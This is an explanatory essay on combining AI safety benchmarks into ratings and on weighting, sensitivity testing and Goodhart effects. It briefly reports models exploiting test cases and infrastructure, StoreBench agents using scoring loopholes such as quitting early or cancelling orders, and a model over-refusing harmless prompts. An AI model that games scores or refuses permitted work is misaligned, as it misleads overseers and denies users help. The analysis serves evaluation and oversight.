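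Results from GPT-5 and o3 show the same pattern, although the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Legitimate users benefit less from the gains in helpfulness. In the AI-graded comparison, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety education scores 2, so some of the gain on malicious prompts may come from more informative refusals. The grader scored helpfulness only for replies it rated safe.

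Partial answers still leave some people without the information they need. When asked the neutral fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a checklist. A licensed professional would have to get the figures elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows when a partial answer is best. Suppose one full answer to a malicious user does as much harm as 100 wrongful refusals, and a partial answer does 10% of that harm but gives a legitimate user 70% of what they need. The table gives the total harm from each policy for 1,000 similar requests, measured in wrongful refusals.

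| Harmful requests per 1,000 | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 310 | 999 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 397 | 990 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,270 | 900 |

The full answer is best in the first row, the partial answer in the second and refusal in the third. If one harmful answer were instead as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, the partial answer would be best in the first row and refusal in the second. Partial answers therefore reduce the total harm from errors, but the developer still needs to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer to know when to give them.

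They also make wrongful refusal harder to measure. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that shuts down even safe related requests. Grade 2 covers partial answers and refusals that offer a useful alternative. If an evaluator counts only grades 3 to 5 as refusals, a developer could cut its wrongful refusal rate to zero by adding a useful suggestion to every refusal, even if no legitimate user got the answer they asked for. The evaluator should instead ask legitimate users how much of their task each kind of reply let them finish, and use their answers in place of the 70% assumed here.

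## Combining several benchmarks, raters or stakeholders into one rating

Many buyers and officials look up a published rating instead of working out for themselves how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. The rating's compilers have already decided how much each test or each expert's opinion counts. The compilers of three such ratings, HELM Safety, AILuminate and the AI Safety Index, use quite different methods.

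### An average, a relative grade and an expert panel

HELM Safety puts a model's results on five benchmarks on a common scale from 0 to 1 and takes the plain mean, so each benchmark has a weight of 0.2. A gain of 0.10 on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, therefore makes up for a loss of 0.10 on HarmBench, which includes requests for help with weapons. Test items in shorter benchmarks count for more, so an item in a benchmark of 100 would count four times as much as an item in a benchmark of 400. Stanford publishes the separate scores, so a reader who dislikes the weights can calculate a different average.

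AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version, which tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and defamation. A set of AI evaluators decides whether each reply violates the benchmark's rules. A chatbot's share of violating replies determines which of five grades it gets, mostly by comparison with a reference system's share. The last column shows the cut-offs for an invented case in which the reference system violates the rules in 2% of its replies.

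| Grade | Rule | Violating replies, if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference | 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

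MLCommons takes the two best-scoring freely downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. At least two such models will therefore always earn a Good or better. The standard for all models rises as these small models improve.

A relative grade doesn't show whether a system is safe enough. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means a risk as low as the reference's or lower, not the absence of risk. The grades also don't show progress over time. If the reference improved from 2% violating replies to 0.5%, a system with 1.2% would fall from Good to Fair without having changed. The grades are also coarse. Among the 2024 models MLCommons graded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B both got Very Good.

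The overall grade pools the replies from all 12 categories. The official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts, according to MLCommons. Suppose each category had 1,000 of them, and a system gave 100 dangerous replies about weapons and none about anything else. Its overall failure rate would be 0.83%, which earns a Very Good in the table above. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which would make the 10% failure rate on weapons much easier to notice.

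Errors by the evaluators add to the uncertainty. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they often flag acceptable replies, and the error band around a result can span several grades. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference system's score has the same bias, which largely cancels out when the two systems are compared. The bias still affects the Excellent grade, which depends on an absolute rate. If the evaluators wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable replies, even a perfect system would exceed the 0.1% limit.

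The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies rather than models. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven reviewers gave each company a letter grade for each domain within their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

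HELM Safety is one of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, but nobody can tell how much it affected the result because the reviewers set no fixed weights for indicators. Weighting the domains equally also favours indicators in domains that have fewer of them. If a reviewer had weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in Existential Safety would have counted for 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten in Information Sharing for 1/60. One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did.

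The institute publishes its evidence, the domain grades and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A published C could mean that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. In the second case, readers would want to know whether the reviewers disagreed about the facts or about which facts mattered.

### Re-weighting the AI Safety Index

Because the institute publishes domain grades, a reader can test how much the ranking depends on the equal weights for domains. These are the grades of the six highest-ranked companies:

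| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F |
| Current Harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D |
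| Published overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are at least as high as those of the three companies to its right, so no set of weights can reverse that order. But the institute writes that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, where it and Anthropic have the same letter grade, so enough weight on that domain could put OpenAI ahead on the unrounded scores.

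The order of the lower-ranked companies is more sensitive to the weights. The index counts a C- as 1.7, a D+ as 1.3, a D as 1.0, a D- as 0.7 and an F as 0. If Current Harms has weight w and the other five domains share the rest equally, Meta scores 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w) and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, scores 1.7w + 0.34(1 − w). Z.ai overtakes Meta when w exceeds 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%, and Alibaba Cloud does so at about 39%.

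These crossing points are approximate. The institute seems to round grades down, since xAI's overall score of 0.65 earns an F even though a D- starts at 0.7. Given that rounding and the published overall scores, the weight at which Z.ai overtakes Meta could be anywhere from about 38% to 49%. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades also match or beat Z.ai's in every domain, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher.

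Some readers could defend giving Current Harms a weight of 44%, nearly three times the sixth that the institute uses. The domain covers models' performance on safety benchmarks, as well as serious incidents, privacy and military use. A business that wants a chatbot for its customers may care more about these than about whistleblowing policies. An overseer worried about losing control of future systems would give more weight to Existential Safety, but that wouldn't help separate Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because all three got an F in that domain.

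### When each metric gets a vote

A rater who wants to avoid setting weights can rank the systems on each metric and count each ranking as one vote. Among the three versions of the assistant, B beats each of A and C on two of the three metrics, and A beats C on two, so the majority order is B, A, C. This method ignores the size of the gaps, so B's lead of one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks over A counts as much as A's lead of three percentage points over B on harmful compliance.

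Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the formal logic results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The comparison also gives models credit for fast, short answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
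| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These comparisons form a cycle, so no model ranks first.

Other voting rules avoid cycles but have other faults. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

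- **It accepts any combination of rankings.** The rater can't rule out awkward results in advance.
- **It produces a consistent order.** If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- **It respects unanimity.** If A is better than B on every metric, A ranks above B.
- **It has no dictator.** No single metric determines the order regardless of the others.
- **It ignores irrelevant options.** The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two, so adding C can't change it.

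The theorem doesn't rule out the additive formula, because that formula uses the size of the differences as well as the order. But the formula needs the weights that voting was meant to avoid.

A common voting rule averages each model's ranks across the metrics. Gordienko and colleagues show how this rule breaks the last condition when it ranks models on MMLU's world history questions. When they added Llama-2 to a list of 15 models, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and didn't change GPT-3.5's.

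The researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, and in 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. The first figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers searched many combinations of three metrics and three models in each subject and counted the subject if they found a single cycle.

They also identified three patterns in the rankings that rule out cycles. Two of them require an odd number of metrics:

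- **Single-peaked rankings.** Someone can line up the models so that each metric has one best point, and models do worse on that metric the further they are from it on either side.
- **Separable groups.** Within any set of models, there is a group that every metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-agreement.** Any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

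Filter settings are a natural example of the first pattern. When a developer orders its settings by strictness, harmful compliance is lowest with the strictest filter and wrongful refusal is lowest with no filter. If a third metric, such as user satisfaction, is best at a setting in between, a majority vote across the three metrics selects that setting. Models from different companies are less likely to fit this pattern, because they differ in more than strictness.

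Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. At least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a consistent order, and it gave one in 93.65% of the individual comparisons. However, most of these involved only three to five models, and many of the metrics were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy. The share of comparisons with a consistent order fell to 80.84% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, and was 58.48% with nine models and four metrics.

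All this evidence comes from tests of capability and efficiency, so the rates for safety ratings could be quite different. They may well be worse, because safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often rank models in unrelated or even opposite orders.

A rater who finds a cycle can still publish a useful result. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other, even if the rest form a cycle. If none does, the rater can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on seven machine-learning methods and 80 datasets, using accuracy and two measures of speed. Forty datasets gave a consistent order, another 21 had one method that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. Either a single winner or a shortlist could be enough for an overseer who only needs to decide which systems to examine more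 closely.

### Benchmarks that repeat one another

Adding benchmarks to make a rating more robust can create new problems. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem in 2024 to show a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tests in a collection differ in how they rank models, the more easily an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking. Adding tests that agree with the existing ones avoids this instability, but it gives extra weight to whatever those tests measure.

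Overlapping benchmarks give refusal about 80% of the weight in HELM Safety, because four of its five benchmarks include tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The fifth, BBQ, tests bias. Suppose model X scores 0.95 on each of the four and 0.60 on BBQ, while model Y scores 0.85 on each of the four and 0.95 on BBQ. X has the higher average, 0.88 to 0.87. If the four shared the weight of a single benchmark, refusal and bias would each count for half, and Y would win by 0.90 to 0.775.

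*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes a general way to share weight among near-duplicate tests. The rater first measures the distance between every pair of tests. A function that meets several conditions then uses these distances to assign the weights. Every test gets some weight, and very similar tests get nearly equal weights. A slight change to a test changes the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy takes weight from the tests close to it and leaves distant ones almost unaffected. A company therefore couldn't gain much by persuading a rater to include ten more versions of a test its model does well on.

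The method leaves the rater to choose how to measure distance, which is difficult for safety benchmarks. If distance is based on subject, two refusal benchmarks are near-duplicates and should share weight, but they may rank models so differently that they deserve separate weights. The shared weights also don't reflect importance. Bias gets half the total in the example only because it is different from refusal, so an overseer who considers dangerous answers worse than biased ones would still need to adjust the weights.

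### Combining people's judgements

The hospital has a similar problem when it combines the views of different groups. Suppose its doctors and its patients' representatives have each agreed on a set of weights. The doctors care mostly about dangerous answers, while the patients care more about assistants that refuse to help them.

| Group | Weights (compliance, refusal, actions) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
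| Doctors | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.665 |
| Patients | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.615 |
| Average of the two | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.64 |

C has the highest average, although neither group would choose it. It could be a fair compromise, because each group rates it only 0.075 below its favourite, whereas the patients rate A 0.20 below their favourite and the doctors rate B 0.20 below theirs. But this assumes that a difference of 0.1 matters equally on both groups' scales, which the procedure doesn't establish. C also takes the most unauthorised actions of the three, 8 per 1,000 tasks, and a committee that saw only its average of 0.64 might not notice.

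Here the hospital gets the same totals whether it averages the weights or the scores, because both groups use the same value functions. If the patients thought that the first few wrongful refusals hardly mattered and the doctors disagreed, averaging the weights would leave that disagreement out. The analyst would have to calculate each group's scores with its own value functions and then average the scores.

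Either way, somebody has to decide how much each group counts. B wins if the doctors get less than 37.5% of the weight, C wins between 37.5% and 62.5%, and A wins above that. If the committee has nine doctors and three patients, and the analyst averages over individuals, the doctors get 75% of the weight and A wins, without anyone having discussed how much each group should count.

Reporting the groups separately avoids this. The first two rows of the table show that the doctors prefer A, the patients prefer B, and both accept C as second best. The hospital still has to choose, but it can justify its choice, for example by pointing out that the patients bear most of the harm from both kinds of error.

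Disagreement among raters can also reveal something about the harm. To train its evaluators, MLCommons had three people label each sampled reply and used the majority's answer. A reply that one person in three considers a violation therefore gets the same label as one that nobody objects to. The dissenter may have made a mistake or noticed something the others missed. MLCommons arranged for psychiatric experts to examine replies about suicide and self-harm because average annotators may miss unacceptable ones. Whoever combines the labels could keep the individual ones and examine the replies on which people split. Better instructions should resolve any disagreement that comes from unclear wording. If doctors and patients, or people in different countries, still disagree, averaging would hide a real difference in how the reply affects them.

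### Who can challenge the rating

Asking more groups for weights gives them only limited influence. *The Benchmark Trap* draws on political philosopher Iris Marion Young's description of powerlessness as a form of oppression, in which people can take part in a practice and still have no authority over its terms. The paper argues that many users and researchers in AI evaluation are in this position. A few well-funded institutions decide what counts as success, everyone else has to compete or choose on those terms, and the results look like neutral facts. It adds that including marginalised communities changes little if their views of what makes a good model or a harmful answer remain excluded.

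By this standard, the hospital's patients have little power if they can weight three metrics but can't add a fourth. A similar criticism applies to AILuminate, whose working group was open to anyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period and that the rules follow American cultural norms.

The critique is mainly a philosophical argument about benchmarks in general, and many of its examples concern capability, so it doesn't show that a particular safety rating is wrong. Giving outsiders more access could also help developers tune their models to pass, which is why MLCommons keeps half its prompts and the details of its evaluators secret. A patients' group can't dispute a verdict on a prompt it has never seen, but publishing every prompt would soon make high grades less informative. An independent panel that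 could inspect the hidden prompts and hear complaints would reduce this conflict, as would letting affected groups help write the rules for judging replies, which MLCommons already publishes.

### The case for one number

MLCommons publishes a single top-level grade because people without technical training have to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system or permit its use, and they can't get that answer from 12 separate grades. Without an official total, many readers would make up their own, and companies could advertise whichever of the 12 grades looked best. If the weights are published, critics can at least recalculate the total, as they can with the AI Safety Index's domains. A single ranking is also easier for journalists to report, which puts pressure on companies near the bottom.

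These are good reasons to publish a total, but not to publish it alone. The total is most useful when its readers face the same decision and roughly agree on the weights. A hospital regulator could reasonably give a single grade to each assistant that answers patients' messages. A public rater with more varied readers could let them set their own weights on its website.

Whoever the readers are, the rater can publish the component scores, the error band and the weight at which the leading systems change places alongside the overall rating. If the groups consulted disagree about which system is best, the rater can report each group's total. It can also cap the overall grade when a system does badly on a severe hazard, so that a chatbot rated Poor for weapons could never be rated Very Good overall.

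## Testing, recording and revising the choice

The hospital's committee and the patients' representatives disagree about how much wrongful refusal should count. Before they debate this, an analyst can check whether the disagreement would change the choice of assistant.

### The weight at which the choice changes

The committee's swing weights were 100 points for harmful compliance, 80 for unauthorised actions and 20 for wrongful refusal. The analyst keeps the first two in the ratio of 5 to 4 and lets r stand for wrongful refusal's share of the total weight:

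V(A) = 0.711(1 − r) + 0.30r

V(B) = 0.589(1 − r) + 0.80r

A and B have equal totals when r is about 0.196, which is 44 points on the committee's scale. A leads at lower weights and B at higher ones, while C trails B at every value of r. Raising wrongful refusal from 20 points to 40 would leave A in the lead, so a member who wants that change has no reason to hold up the meeting. A patients' representative who would give it 60 points does have a reason, because B would then lead.

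At the break-even, each percentage point of harmful compliance counts as much as about 4.5 percentage points of wrongful refusal. The nurse whose answers ranged from 6 to 14 therefore favours A throughout her range, provided she accepts the committee's weight for unauthorised actions. That weight matters little here, because if the other two metrics keep their points, A stays ahead until unauthorised actions get 200 points.

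Changing one weight at a time can miss a reversal. A still leads if wrongful refusal gets 40 points or if harmful compliance drops to 90, but B leads if both change.

The scores need the same testing as the weights. With the committee's weights, A leads B by 0.06. If the developer tested each version on 400 harmful requests, sampling error in the compliance rates alone gives that lead a standard error of about 0.065. If the analyst draws the rates at random from their margins of error, B scores higher in about 18% of draws. The committee might learn more from further testing than from discussing the weights again.

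### Trying every weighting

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) proposed a more general check, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which needs no stated weights. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and counts how often each option comes first. It also averages the weights under which an option wins, which shows what priorities would typically lead someone to choose it. A later version, *SMAA-2*, also counts how often each option comes second, third and so on.

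For three metrics, one can calculate the results exactly:

| Version | First, if every weighting is equally likely | Last, on the same assumption | Average weights when first (compliance, refusal, actions) | First, if only the order of the weights is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9% | 30.9% | 0.62, 0.12, 0.26 | 87.5% |
| B | 70.6% | 13.0% | 0.21, 0.42, 0.37 | 12.5% |
| C | 2.5% | 56.1% | 0.61, 0.36, 0.03 | 0% |

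The last column includes only weightings that put compliance first, actions second and refusal third. B's large share in the first column comes mostly from weightings that don't follow that order, including some that give nearly all the weight to refusal. If the evaluator accepts the order, those weightings are irrelevant and A is the better-supported choice.

*Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis* points out that an option can suit some people very well and others very badly, so it is worth reporting how often each option ranks last. Option A is an example, since it ranks last more often than first when all weightings are equally likely.

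An acceptability share depends on how likely each weighting is assumed to be. It should not be read as the probability that a version is the right choice, or as the share of people who would choose it. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) note in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* that analysts generally treat all the sampled weightings as equally probable, which need not be true. They propose asking the decision maker to compare some options, finding a weighting that fits the answers, and giving other weightings less probability the further they are from it.

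Equal probability isn't neutral either, because the meaning of a weight depends on the metric's range. If the analyst shortens the range for harmful compliance from 0–10% to 0–5%, A's share rises from 26.9% to 44.7% and B's falls from 70.6% to 51.5%, even though the assistants' behaviour hasn't changed. The method also takes as given the metrics, the value functions and the decision to add them up, so an assistant can have a high share even if the metrics omit a harm.

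It is most useful when people can't agree on weights or have a stake in them. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the Global AI Index's ranking of 62 countries, partly because countries that feel disadvantaged can dispute any fixed weights. The paper built a new ranking from each country's probability of holding each position.

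### Two published checks

Evaluators usually test only a few alternative weightings. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had AI models run a simulated online clothes shop. StoreBench measures competence rather than safety, but its composite score has the same structure as many safety ratings. The score gives 0.7 of the weight to business results, 0.2 to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 0.1 to continuity (whether the agent keeps attending to the shop). The researchers tried two other weightings, one with more weight on reliability and one with business results alone. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had close scores in the middle of the ranking, changed places.

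The component scores show that no weights can reverse the order of the top four models, which is a stronger conclusion than those trials support. All seven models have full marks for continuity, and each of the top four scores higher than the next on both business and reliability. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol can swap places, which happens when reliability's weight exceeds about 0.31 and continuity's stays at 0.1.

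The researchers left their human experts out of this check. The experts beat the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 0.708 to 0.700, but only because they were more reliable. If reliability's weight fell below about 0.13 and the difference went to business, the model would lead. The ranking depends even more on which human attempts are counted. In three of the 33 cases, the researchers had replaced a completed human attempt with a later one. Using the earliest completed attempts lowers the experts' average to 0.656, which puts them behind two models.

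Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether models switch from reporting expert opinion to giving their own view when asked. Their score combines three measures: first-person wording (weight 0.2), sentences that take a position (0.5) and the change in a reply's overall meaning (0.3). It also adds a bonus for consistent positions. The same four models took the top four places under every combined rule they tried. Liu and Ren concluded that the order within the top three depends on the weights and declined to name a winner.

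Their table could still give a reader too much confidence in DeepSeek-V3.2, which came first under every combined rule, because all of those rules gave the third measure at least 0.20 of the weight. If the first two measures keep their ratio of 2 to 5, Gemma-3-27B takes the lead once the third measure's weight drops below about 0.17. Liu and Ren also think the third measure compares the wrong pair of prompts, and suggest recalculating it or reporting it separately. Removing it from the score would drop DeepSeek-V3.2 to third.

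Testing a few nearby weightings therefore provides only weak evidence of robustness. The top-ranked option may change just beyond them, and the person who chooses them may have a stake in the result. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* compared the obesity drug rimonabant with a placebo and found that small adjustments to the weights would change the preferred treatment. *On the Monte Carlo weights in multiple criteria decision analysis* proposes finding the smallest change in the weights that would replace the top-ranked option. This takes little extra work, and readers can compare the resulting figure with their own views.

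### When a metric becomes a target

All these checks treat the scores as fixed, but developers change their systems in response to the metrics. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The examples here apply these mechanisms to the hospital.

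| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric contains error, and selecting the best score also selects lucky errors | Ten versions all have a true harmful compliance rate of 3%. On 400 requests each, the best one will typically score below 2% |
| Extremal | The metric tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes | Refusing more requests makes ordinary assistants safer, until one refuses patients in an emergency |
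| Causal | The metric and the goal have a common cause, so raising the metric doesn't advance the goal | Careful developers add more warnings. Adding warnings to a careless assistant doesn't correct its doses |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the metric | A developer trains its assistant on the test prompts |

How much damage selection does depends on the metric's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ:

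M = G + ξ

If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting higher scores still tends to improve the goal, with diminishing returns. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the highest scores mostly reflect error. Among those top scores, a higher score can go with a lower value of the goal. A rater can't tell from average accuracy which case applies, because the cases differ in rare, extreme errors.

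### Objectives left out of the score

A metric can be accurate and still cause harm if the score leaves out something else that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how bad this can get in a simple model. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives an AI agent an objective that includes only some of them. The model has four main assumptions:

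- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- Resources are limited, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum level.
- The agent keeps improving its objective until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This is because the agent can trade any remaining amount of an omitted attribute for more of an included one.

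Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the objective. Utility is the sum of the four levels. No level can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the first two attributes raises the total at first, to 20 when all four are at 5. If the system continues until the last two reach zero, the first two rise to about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1, lower than at the start. The objective rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

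According to the second theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large when the omitted attributes can fall far enough and extreme amounts of one attribute cannot make up for ever lower levels of another.

The result doesn't mean that every incomplete safety score does harm. Choosing once among three finished assistants is very different from optimising a score indefinitely. The assumption about limited resources can also fail, because better training may reduce measured and unmeasured harms together. The theorem is more relevant when a developer tunes one product to the same score for years with a fixed budget. For example, the hospital's score leaves out disclosures of records, so time spent preventing them wouldn't raise the product's score.

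Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in theory, the person can benefit from changing the objective at regular intervals in response to the current state of the world. To do this, the hospital would have to use complaints and samples of real conversations to monitor harms it doesn't score.

### Recent cases of gamed scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately, but warned that later models might. In 2025, METR reported that frontier models had exploited visible test cases or the test infrastructure instead of doing the intended task. Ulurmak and Kurban treat these as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how often models behave this way. They also caution that a symptom such as a suspiciously high score doesn't show which form of Goodhart's law is at work.

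There is less evidence for safety scores specifically. In one example, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo selected a merged Llama model partly for refusing harmful prompts, and it also refused many harmless ones, even though nobody had cheated.

StoreBench lists its scoring loopholes in unusual detail. Its developers found them by auditing 756 early trials and searching their code. An agent could quit after 5 of 60 periods and still get full marks for continuity, because the formula divided by the number of periods it had played. It could also cancel every open order at the end without a penalty, and in 478 trials agents escaped at least five obligations that way. An agent that refunded customers only 80% still earned full credit for handling returns.

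Raghuvanshi and colleagues closed each loophole, wrote a test to keep it closed and built a scripted agent that tries to exploit them all. That agent now averages 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for scripted agents that trade honestly. These measures protect well against known loopholes, but there could still be others that nobody has found.

### Hidden tests, rotation and fixed weights

Held-out tests make it harder to tune a system to particular prompts. StoreBench released its scoring code and five training tasks but kept the evaluation tasks private. An overseer can also compare results on public and hidden prompts of similar difficulty. If version A complied with 2% of 400 public prompts and 6% of 400 hidden ones, the gap would be about 2.9 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The developer might have trained on the public prompts or on very similar material.

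Hidden prompts become less secure with every use, so the overseer has to replace them from time to time. If it replaces them all at once, it can't tell whether a lower score reflects a worse system or harder prompts. Replacing a quarter at a time leaves enough old prompts for a comparison.

A developer can also tune weights and thresholds after the results come in. Once it has seen the scores for A, B and C, it can find weights that favour any of the three. To prevent this, the overseer can have the weights, thresholds and number of permitted attempts deposited with a third party before testing. StoreBench does something similar in software by recording a digital fingerprint of its scoring calibration and rejecting any trial whose fingerprint doesn't match.

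If developers know the weights beforehand, they can concentrate on the metrics that count most, but keeping the weights secret is worse because the people affected can't object until it is too late. A reasonable compromise is to publish the objectives, ranges, weights and thresholds, and hide the test items.

### A record of the choice

The committee needs a written record so that someone who missed the meetings can find the weak points. Writing it can also expose a mistake. The totals so far are for each assistant working alone, but no version meets the committee's limit on dangerous answers unless nurses approve the answers. If the nurses catch three in four errors, B leads by about 0.80 to 0.75 with the same weights, and B would still lead if wrongful refusal had no weight.

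However, B then has no margin below the limit. If the nurses catch between 37.5% and 75% of errors, A stays within it and B doesn't. The choice therefore depends more on the nurses' success rate, which the hospital can measure, than on the weight that started the argument. The committee might record its decision like this:

| Entry | The hospital's record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Start the six-month trial with version A, with a nurse approving every reply about medicines. The committee also considered B and C with the same check, and the telephone service |
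| Harms not measured | Self-harm after a conversation, disclosures to the wrong person, and reliance on the assistant in place of a doctor. Messages about self-harm go straight to a nurse, and the assistant has no access to medical records for now |
| Validity evidence | Tests of single requests only, 400 per version. No evidence yet on long conversations |
| Ranges | Harmful compliance 0–10%, wrongful refusal 0–20%, unauthorised actions 0–10 per 1,000 tasks, all with straight-line values |
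| Weights and their source | 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, from the committee's swing weighting. Members had already seen the scores. Patients' representatives gave 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 |
| Thresholds | At most 10 dangerous answers expected in 800 risky messages, and at most 5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks |
| Sensitivity | Without nurses' approval, A leads until wrongful refusal exceeds 0.196 of the weight. If nurses catch 75% of errors, B leads but only just meets the limit |
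| Triggers for revision | The nurses' measured success rate after one month, a new version of the model, any serious injury or disclosure, or a new kind of harm in the logs |

The hospital should decide in advance what it will do when the first trigger is met, so that a bad month is harder to explain away. It switches to B if the nurses clearly catch more than 75% of errors, and stops the trial if they catch fewer than 37.5%.

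### Learning and moving the goalposts

An overseer who never changes a metric will keep using it after developers have learned to beat it. But a company can also lower its standards and call the change "learning", and several AI companies have loosened their safety pledges as competition increased. Timing alone doesn't show whether a change fixes a metric or lowers the standard, because people usually discover a metric's faults by looking at results.

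A useful test of a change is whether the reason for it would apply equally if the results had favoured somebody else. StoreBench's corrections pass this test fairly well. Most closed loopholes, but two removed unfair penalties, including one for agents that repaid a customer in full by instalments. When one task failed a requirement that good judgement should earn more than mere activity, the developers redesigned the task and kept the requirement.

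Liu and Ren handled a known flaw differently. One of their measures depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a model can change every model's score. They kept the formula for the published results, recommended a fixed scale for the next version, and asked for a conversion between the two so that readers can tell whether a score changed because of the model or the scale.

The hospital could apply the same rule to its limit on dangerous answers. If doctors find that graders had been counting harmless replies as dangerous, the committee should correct the count for all versions, past and present, and publish both sets of results. If B produces 14 dangerous answers and the committee then decides that 15 is tolerable, it needs a reason unrelated to B. Someone with no stake in the trial should approve the change before it takes effect.

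An overseer reviewing such a decision should ask for the component scores and their ranges, the break-even weights between the leading options, and the results of every attempt, including failed ones. It should also ask for the date each weight and threshold was set, and for scores under both the old and new rules whenever a rule has changed. A developer that did the work properly will already have all of this, so a long delay in producing it is a reason to look more closely.
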